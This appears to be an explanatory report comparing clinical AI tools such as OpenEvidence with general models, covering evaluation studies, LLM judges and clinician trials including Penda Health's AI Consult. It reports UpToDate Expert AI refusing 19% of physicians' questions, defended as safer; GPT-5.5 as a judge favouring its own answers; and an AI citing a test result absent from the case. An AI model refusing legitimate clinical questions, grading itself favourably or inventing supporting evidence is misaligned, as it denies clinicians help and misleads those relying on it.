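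Supplying the context also doesn't guarantee the system will use it. The clinicians in Benjamin's study stated their country in every prompt and still got mostly American sources. Naming the guideline worked only about a third of the time in Bazerbachi's experiment. Attaching the whole document worked well, but a doctor who has the right guideline open has little need to ask the system. It makes more sense for the hospital or the developer to load the local guidelines once, for everyone.

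The system can prompt the clinician for facts about the patient. Before recommending nitrofurantoin, it could check whether the woman is pregnant and whether she has kidney disease. Two short questions take a few seconds, and the clinician doesn't have to know in advance that the answers matter. If the system can't prompt for these facts, it can put the conditions for its recommendation in the first line of the answer, where a doctor in a hurry will see them.

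## Are specialised clinical tools better than general models, and why do studies disagree?

A hospital that wants a question answering system can buy a product built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, or use a general model such as GPT or Gemini. In June 2026 two research teams published direct comparisons. One found that general models gave better answers, and the other found that OpenEvidence did.

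### What each study found

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of the UpToDate reference work, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All five answered 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of rubric-graded conversations. The five systems also answered 100 real questions that physicians had put to NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT.

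Twelve physicians graded the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The table gives the results Dennstädt reported in *Medicine*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
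| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions in 500, but the gap on HealthBench was much wider. On the real questions, the general models scored about 0.3 points higher, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* adds that they did better on most individual questions. The clinical products did about as well as Google AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, although in their comments they often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google.

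Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, and seven colleagues released the second study as a preprint later that month. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* compares OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. The study used pairwise comparison, in which a grader sees two answers to the same question and judges which is better. The graders were 149 American physicians, who saw questions from their own specialty and did not know which systems had answered. They compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and could call the two about equal.

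The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost.

For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with ties in the other 40.3%. The win difference is 45.0 − 14.7, or about 30 percentage points. OpenEvidence's average win difference on accuracy against the other three systems was 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities, with its widest margin on source quality, where it scored 38.8.

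A win difference doesn't show how many ties there were. A 30-point difference could mean 30 wins and 70 ties in 100 comparisons, or 65 wins and 35 losses. In this study, ties were common, and OpenEvidence won fewer than half of its accuracy comparisons against each rival. Most of the preferences were also mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win and "much worse" as a loss, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. So both studies found fairly modest differences when physicians graded answers to real questions, but in opposite directions.

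### The same benchmark with opposite results

Both teams used HealthBench, so their results on it are the most useful clue to why they disagree. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. But when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy (3.3 to 25.3).

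The questions can't explain much of that reversal, since both sets came from the same benchmark. The teams used different samples and tested different versions of GPT and Claude, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies and went from well ahead of OpenEvidence to behind it. The grading seems the likelier cause. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the NYU team used a panel of three AI models to assess the benchmark answers. Feng's graders were physicians who had no checklist and could choose whichever answer they preferred.

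HealthBench covers questions from the public as well as clinicians, and its criteria give credit for advice that suits the public. OpenEvidence's answers are meant for doctors, so they may lose points for omitting things a doctor already knows, such as when to call an ambulance. A low score would then be misleading for a clinical reference tool, even though it would be fair for a patient's chatbot.

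### Where the questions came from

The real questions in the NYU study came from physicians using a version of GPT, and those in Feng's study came from physicians using OpenEvidence. In both studies, the kind of system those physicians had been using performed better.

OpenEvidence's larger lead could easily come from being tested on the kind of questions it usually receives. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each system mostly receives the questions it handles well. OpenEvidence's developers have also had millions of such questions to learn from. Its smaller lead on HealthBench fits this explanation, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

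Question length may be another difference. Oermann told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. But the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published don't look long. They include "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease", and the longest has about 30 words. Some of the other 600 may be much longer, since half of the original sample contained information about a patient.

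Feng's questions also differ from those OpenEvidence normally receives. The company sampled 100 from each of 36 specialties, so rare specialties count for more than they do in practice. The sample excludes follow-up questions, and a language model lightly reworded the rest to protect privacy.

### Who did the grading

The NYU study used 12 graders from one institution and did not report matching their specialties to the questions. Feng's 149 graders worked in 36 states and saw only questions from their own field, where they were more likely to notice a mistake. Graders outside the field may rely more on how well an answer reads. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that general models have an edge there because they are more fluent and conversational. If the NYU graders were judging questions outside their specialties, that could have helped the general models.

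Specialists are not always the right judges of whether an answer is useful. Many questions to OpenEvidence fall outside the asker's specialty, and an answer that satisfies a kidney specialist may be too brief for a family doctor. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching raters to questions by specialty may make accuracy ratings better but clinical utility ratings worse.

The NYU team had fewer graders than Feng's study, but three physicians scored every answer. Feng's questions had an average of 1.9 ratings each, spread over six possible pairs of systems. Feng's study is therefore better for averaging over many questions and specialties, but it can't reliably show which system did best on any one question.

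Feng's graders also worked quickly, taking a median of 127 seconds per comparison. One published pair of answers runs to more than 500 words, which takes most people about two minutes to read once. The physicians therefore had little time to look anything up, so their accuracy ratings must mostly reflect what they already knew.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Feng and colleagues argue that pairwise comparison is more accurate than scoring against a rubric. They cite *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested both methods with the same pool of lawyers. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality, and the lawyers made about 1,500 judgements of them by each method.

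The pairwise judgements recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Single judgements separated better answers from worse ones much less clearly. A pairwise judgement favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. The pairwise comparisons also took less than half the time of rubric scoring.

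It isn't clear how far this applies to medicine. The quality of a legal memo depends on judgement and presentation, which readers can often assess by comparing two drafts. A medical answer can read well and still contain a tenfold dosing error, which a grader would catch using a rubric that gives the correct dose. Yang and colleagues also note that preferences are harder to break down and audit afterwards. For the real questions, the NYU physicians scored each answer on four broad qualities instead of using a detailed checklist, and the legal experiment did not test that method.

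Asking graders to pick a winner, rather than score each answer separately, could make OpenEvidence's lead look larger, but it probably wouldn't change which system came out ahead. When most answers deserve a 3 or a 4, separate scores bunch together near the top, while picking a winner reveals small differences. A pairwise comparison has a winner even when both answers are dangerous, so Feng's results can't show how often any system was wrong.

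Whether specialised or general tools score higher can depend on which qualities graders rate. Two of the five qualities rated in Feng's study concern sources, which OpenEvidence is designed to provide, while none of the four in the NYU study do. The NYU graders rated clarity, which may favour general models. But the choice of qualities doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because graders in both studies rated correctness and the results differed on that too.

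### Refusals

UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the real questions in the NYU study, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. How the study scored refusals could change where the tool ranks on answer quality. If each refusal received the minimum score of 1, its actual answers must have averaged about 3.7, level with the best general model. If its average score of 3.17 excludes refusals, its answers were worse than those of every other system.

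In The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, defends the refusals, saying that declining risky or underspecified questions may be safer. That may be true for some of the questions, but physicians had asked them in the course of their work, and a tool that declines one in five often sends clinicians elsewhere.

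### Length, citations and prompts

Graders tend to prefer longer answers. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, while the other three systems wrote answers of similar length. The table shows each system's win difference on accuracy, in percentage points, when its answer was longer and when it was shorter.

| System | When longer | When shorter |
|---|---|---|
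| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

Length probably explains much of GPT-5.5's last place, but not OpenEvidence's first place, because OpenEvidence did well even when its answer was shorter. Longer answers can also score better on HealthBench, because each extra point may meet another criterion. A GPT model scored best in the NYU study's HealthBench test, so the same company's models came first under one method and last under the other, although the versions differed.

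Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about a third of the graders to see each answer's references and the rest to see only its text. When references were visible, OpenEvidence's win difference on verifiability rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points, while Claude's fell from −8.6 to −34.0. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy also grew. They based their main result on the text-only version because references can reveal which system wrote an answer.

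This was a cautious choice, but it meant that 100 physicians rated the answers' sources and verifiability without seeing the references. They may have been responding to guidelines named in the text, or to an authoritative tone. Clinicians see the references in practice, so the text-only results may understate what OpenEvidence offers them. Neither version shows whether the references support the answers.

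Hiding the systems' names from raters matters for a similar reason. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers from OpenEvidence and two older GPT models, first with the names shown and then with them hidden. The second stage used different questions, so a change in the ratings couldn't be attributed solely to hiding the names.

Prompts and access may have favoured different sides in the two studies. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few instructions on how to answer a doctor, while OpenEvidence has such instructions built in. A hospital might narrow the gap by writing a good prompt for GPT-5.5.

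The clinical products may have been at a disadvantage in the NYU study because the researchers typed in every question and collected every answer by hand. They had no programming interface (API) for these products, which would have let software send the questions directly. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both ways, and every one scored lower when the questions were entered by hand. The two rounds of testing were up to a few months apart, so product updates may explain some of the difference.

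### Objections to the NYU study

OpenEvidence called the study irredeemably flawed and sent the editors of *Nature Medicine* a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. One complaint was contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and models could have been trained on their questions. Daniel Nadler, who runs OpenEvidence, told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on them. In September, however, the company promoted Darwin's perfect MedQA score, as Fierce Healthcare reported.

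The journal's reviewers had also raised concerns about the benchmarks. Kucharski confirms from the published review history that the original submission contained only the two benchmarks, and that the authors added the 100 real questions in response. Those questions weren't public, so no model could have memorised them. Contamination may therefore have inflated the benchmark results, but it can't explain the result on the real questions. Rodman and Ghassemi, who didn't work on the study, both considered the real questions its most compelling part.

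OpenEvidence's second complaint alleges a conflict of interest. It says the NYU researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests under the journal's and institution's rules. Kucharski could not assess claims about private events, and no public evidence settles the matter.

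Some of the concern remains even without the allegation. The real questions came from NYU's own GPT system, and the researchers recommend that hospitals develop their own models. A team with that preference might unintentionally choose questions that suit general models. The researchers published sample questions and the scoring scheme but not the full set, so outsiders can't check the selection or repeat the grading.

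### Objections to Feng's study

OpenEvidence approached Feng's group three days after the NYU paper came out. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, sent the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. None of the study's authors works for OpenEvidence, but one of them, Anupam Jena, later worked with three of its employees on the *JAMA* study of its users.

Feng and colleagues took several steps to limit the company's influence. They wrote the analysis plan in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. They also released all the questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can have the same answers regraded. That makes their study much easier to check than NYU's. But these steps can't rule out bias in the choice of questions or graders.

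OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed it. Doctors who are keen on AI may have been more likely to take part, and the email's sender could have led some to guess that OpenEvidence was in the comparison. Registered OpenEvidence users made up 52% of the graders, and they may have recognised its style or preferred what they were used to.

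The results support a modest bias of this kind. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians who used it and 22.6 points among those who didn't. It still led on every quality among non-users, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole result.

Graders also often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% if both had chosen at random. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Random disagreement tends to pull a win difference towards zero, so it is unlikely to have created OpenEvidence's lead. The verifiability result is still hard to interpret, because the graders seem not to have agreed on what verifiability meant.

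### A third comparison

NOHARM helps settle the disagreement because its cases, based on consultations at Stanford, came from neither product's users. For the July 2026 results, Wu and colleagues tested clinical products from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health through their APIs. According to Palmer, these four had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four clinical products were not statistically significant.

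The researchers also tested prompts that asked for complete recommendations in either 200 or 500 words. These prompts improved the general models' answers but made the clinical products' answers worse, probably because the products' developers had already tuned them. The clinical products as a group still outperformed the four best general models with every prompt, so better prompting might reduce OpenEvidence's lead in Feng's study without removing it.

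Contamination is less of a worry here than with MedQA. Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they gave one model the released answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems compared showed that pattern.

NOHARM penalises omissions heavily, which favours systems that list every sensible test and follow-up, and it does not score citations. It includes only systems from companies that agreed to take part, and UpToDate Expert AI was not among them. Even so, it is the best of the three comparisons for a hospital that wants advice on managing patients, and it supports Feng's result more than NYU's.

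Taken together, the studies show a moderate advantage for clinical products over general models used without special instructions, at least for the versions available in mid-2026. They don't show that medical training makes a model better, because the companies keep their designs private and a clinical product may contain a general model with a good search system and a careful prompt. Feng and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as evidence that engineering for a particular group of users helps. Companies have since released newer clinical products and general models.

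### Can language models do the grading?

Feng and colleagues also tested LLM judges by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had judged, again with the systems' names hidden. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems quite differently and gave more extreme verdicts.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

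tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Comparing four systems on five qualities gives 30 pairs, six for each quality. Gemini's average tau of 0.467 means it ordered 22 of the 30 pairs the same way as the physicians. Claude matched them on 19 pairs (tau 0.267) and GPT-5.5 on 12 (tau −0.200). Random ordering would match 15 on average.

GPT-5.5 did so badly as a judge mainly because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians had ranked those answers last on all five qualities. The names were hidden, so the model may have been responding to a familiar style or to claims that matched what it had learned. If it has learned a wrong dose, it will give that dose in its answer and then judge the answer to be correct.

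Combining the three judges into a panel worked less well than using Gemini or Claude alone. The panel's average tau was −0.067, or 14 pairs out of 30. This result is relevant to the NYU study, which also used a panel of three AI models for its benchmark results, although that panel marked answers to benchmark questions rather than choosing between pairs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the judges. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that ranked those two in the opposite order was counted as disagreeing over a difference that may not exist. The researchers also set the judges to do very little reasoning before answering. Judges with a better set-up might agree with physicians more often, but someone would have to test them against physicians before relying on them.

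LLM judges do much better on narrow tasks. In NOHARM, the judge only has to decide whether an answer includes a particular action, such as ordering a urine test. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78). Zhao and colleagues compared an automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 such judgements, and it scored 0.93 out of 1. Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied evidence properly to the patient, which takes more judgement.

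Self-preference also seems to be a smaller problem when the criteria are specific. Wu and colleagues tried judge models from different companies, and those from Anthropic and Google still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks among the general models. The clinical products scored higher than the general models, even though general models had drafted the list of possible actions and done the marking.

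### Who controls the evaluation

Companies influence the evidence on their products even when they don't pay for a study, because they decide who can test those products efficiently. The NOHARM team had to ask repeatedly for API access, and some companies agreed only after the researchers had published sample cases, the scoring scheme and their code. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence will grant access case by case, and only if it can give researchers notes on "how to do this properly". Doximity's chief executive said his company would be selective too.

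Some of this caution is reasonable, since a badly designed test can mislead doctors. But if companies allow only the tests they like, the published results will tend to favour their products. Wolters Kluwer, for example, says it carefully evaluates each request, so a hospital considering UpToDate Expert AI has the NYU study but no NOHARM score to compare with it.

Companies also publicise the results selectively. After the NOHARM update, Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the difference was not statistically significant. In another part of the study, physicians could use anything they liked, and OpenEvidence advertised that it was the most popular AI tool among them. That figure measures how well known the product is, and the NOHARM researchers collected it for a different purpose.

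## Do clinicians decide better, and do patients fare better, with these systems?

A correct answer about nitrofurantoin helps a patient only if the clinician uses it correctly. A doctor who forgets to mention kidney disease may get advice suited to a patient with healthy kidneys. A doctor in a hurry may miss a condition attached to the dose, and another may read the whole answer but still prescribe the usual drug. If the answer is wrong, the doctor may follow it. Testing the software alone can't show how often any of this happens, so researchers have to study clinicians using it.

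Clinicians' performance on written cases is the easiest thing to measure. In real clinics, researchers can measure the process of care, such as whether the clinician prescribed a suitable antibiotic, or outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two. Researchers can attribute a change in prescribing to the software fairly easily. Death rates matter more, but they depend on many other things.

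### Early trials on written cases

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through six diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. In their follow-up, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five cases, including which tests to order and whether to treat. McDuff and colleagues gave 20 physicians difficult published cases and asked them to list possible diagnoses, with or without a Google model. The table gives the scores from all three trials, as reported in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*.

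| Trial | Task | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Listing diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 study, having GPT-4 available made almost no difference to physicians' scores, although it could have raised them a great deal. Some physicians probably stuck with their first impressions, and others may have asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case.

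GPT-4 helped more with management. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), the hospital's own account of the trial, reports that physicians with GPT-4 made safer decisions but spent more time on each case. Some of the benefit may have come from thinking for longer, so a clinician who has three minutes for a question may not get the same benefit.

In two of the three trials, the model did clearly better alone than with a physician. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes reduces accuracy. But in these trials someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings, so the model did only the part it does best. Medical Economics notes that most of the evidence for AI working alone comes from simulated cases like these, and that a few studies since 2024 have found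 physicians doing as well or better.

### A 2026 trial with GPT-5.4

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In a more recent test, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 American generalist physicians in April 2026 to write management plans for six cases each from their NOHARM benchmark. The physicians could use internet search and reference works but no AI tools for two cases, GPT-5.4 in a chat window for two, and anything they liked for the other two. The researchers scored the 606 plans with the same rubrics and automatic grader they used for the models.

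Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians couldn't explain the results. Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The gains were modest, and physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below the leading models working alone.

Many physicians hardly used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent it any messages, in a total of 222 cases. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. The difference in scores was larger between physicians who had used AI and those who hadn't, but Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Physicians who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't, and may use it for different kinds of cases.

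Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding everything it recommended would have raised their plans' scores above the score for GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed useful steps that the model missed.

The scoring probably somewhat overstates this waste, since the grader was as strict about unstated steps in physicians' plans as in the models' answers. But the physicians had instructions to be complete, and a referral left out of the plan may not happen. A Stanford seed grant partly funded the study, and several of the researchers consult for Google or Google DeepMind.

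OpenEvidence's claim to be the most popular AI tool in this trial rests on a small difference. OpenEvidence (2026) reports that when physicians could use any tool, they chose its product for 22.3% of responses and all other external AI chatbots combined for 19.8%. That part of the trial had 202 responses, so the difference is about 45 responses versus 40. The comparison also seems to leave out physicians who used the trial's own GPT-5.4 window. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans, and because the physicians picked their own tools, even those associations don't show that a tool helped.

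### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias can go unnoticed in a trial where the advice is generally good, because following it is usually the right decision. To measure the bias, researchers deliberately include errors in the advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an AI system. The system's suggestions were all accurate for half the physicians, while three of the six contained errors for the other half.

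In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited as support a muscle test result that was not in the case.

Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they must have scored about 23 points lower on the other three. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, so training doesn't remove the problem, although it may reduce it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

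An earlier American study did have such a baseline. Bihorac reports that Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, and that accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on did little to help. The model wasn't a language model, but the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation protects the user.

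Physicians can also go on trusting bad advice after seeing that it doesn't work. Viñas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 physicians (described by Khusainov, 2026, in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*). The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system labelled each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following labels that the results contradicted. In one of the experiments, the treatment had no effect (DHInsights, 2026). In practice, clinicians may never learn what happened to a patient, which makes poor advice even harder to notice.

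### How citations affect trust

Those experiments did not use systems that cite the literature. The closest test of such a system is in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). It tested CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports in several rounds, then writes an answer with linked sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

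Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse with it. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that looked things up in the ordinary way, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

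| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is worrying, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

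Trusting a supported answer was still usually the right choice. A physician who always accepted CORA's answer in the top row's 144 disagreements would have been right 121 times (84%). In the bottom row, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements, yet physicians usually ignored it. In this experiment, they lost more correct answers by being too sceptical than by being too trusting. However, CORA may have had an advantage it would not have with real patients, because the questions came from public benchmarks that could have been in its language model's training data.

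The study also can't show that the citations caused physicians to switch, because the physicians judged the citations themselves, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues could test this by showing some physicians the answers with citations and others the same answers without them.

Physicians seem willing to accept advice without citations or a human author. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. By contrast, epocrates reports that 75% of earlier studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, most strongly among experts.

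Treating a system's advice like a colleague's is dangerous unless the two are equally good. A colleague who is unsure will often show it, and a physician may know from experience which specialists to trust on which questions. An adoption rate doesn't show whether physicians accepted the right recommendations.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest studies in real care come from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As the clinical officer types up a visit, the tool checks the notes and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a serious one, with advice.

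Unlike OpenEvidence, AI Consult doesn't require clinicians to ask it anything. It can therefore catch mistakes they haven't noticed, without relying on them to phrase a question well. A good result for AI Consult would not show that systems clinicians have to query, such as OpenEvidence, work too.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a quality improvement study, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with it. Most of the researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

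In a later, more independent trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians reviewed the possible failures without knowing which group the clinician was in.

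Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw rate was slightly higher in the AI group, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

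So the trial didn't show that patients did better, but it didn't show that the tool was useless either. It was too small for the effect it probably had. The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

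where *p* is the average of the two failure rates and *d* is the difference between them. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,400 patients per group, but a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 11,000. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, for which Agweyu and colleagues allowed an extra 50%. That makes about 33,000 patients in total, more than three times as many as they enrolled.

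### Better notes, but no clear change in treatment

The process measures looked better. Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult. The odds of approval were about 70% higher for each. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this result in its headline and the patient outcomes in the text below.

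But that may be too generous, because clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so better records don't necessarily mean better care. The researchers mostly found no difference in the specific decisions they examined. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, avoid unnecessary malaria drugs, or diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so moderate improvements could have gone undetected.

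Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

Clinicians often didn't act on good advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time. In this setting, ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem than following bad advice, as in Wu's trial.

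The experts judged 4.2% of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the tool, but the trial had too few events to rule out a rare harm. Two outside academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in such events.

Individual cases can be more striking than the averages. Michigan Public (2026) carried an interview with Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases show that the tool can help, but harms are less likely to be reported, since a clinician who misses something because the screen was green may never find out.

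The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool may have had less to improve than it would in a weaker clinic. But clinicians with less support might also find it harder to use the tool well.

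Clinicians may also stop using a tool once the novelty wears off. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in the emergency department of a large hospital, found that staff could use the system safely but used it less and less over four weeks. A short trial could therefore overestimate the benefit.

### Trials of OpenEvidence

The registered trials of OpenEvidence are much more modest. In one, internal medicine physicians in Boston and New York research cases using either OpenEvidence or ChatGPT, according to Syfrah, a site that copies trial registrations. This trial can show which of the two helps more, but not whether either is better than an ordinary reference work.

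In another study, residents in family medicine, internal medicine and psychiatry use OpenEvidence while seeing patients. Veeva lists the study's main aim as finding out whether this leads to clinically appropriate decisions. After consulting OpenEvidence, the residents look up the same question in a standard reference tool and record whether doing so changed their conclusion. Syfrah gives a target of 20 participants for what appears to be the same study.

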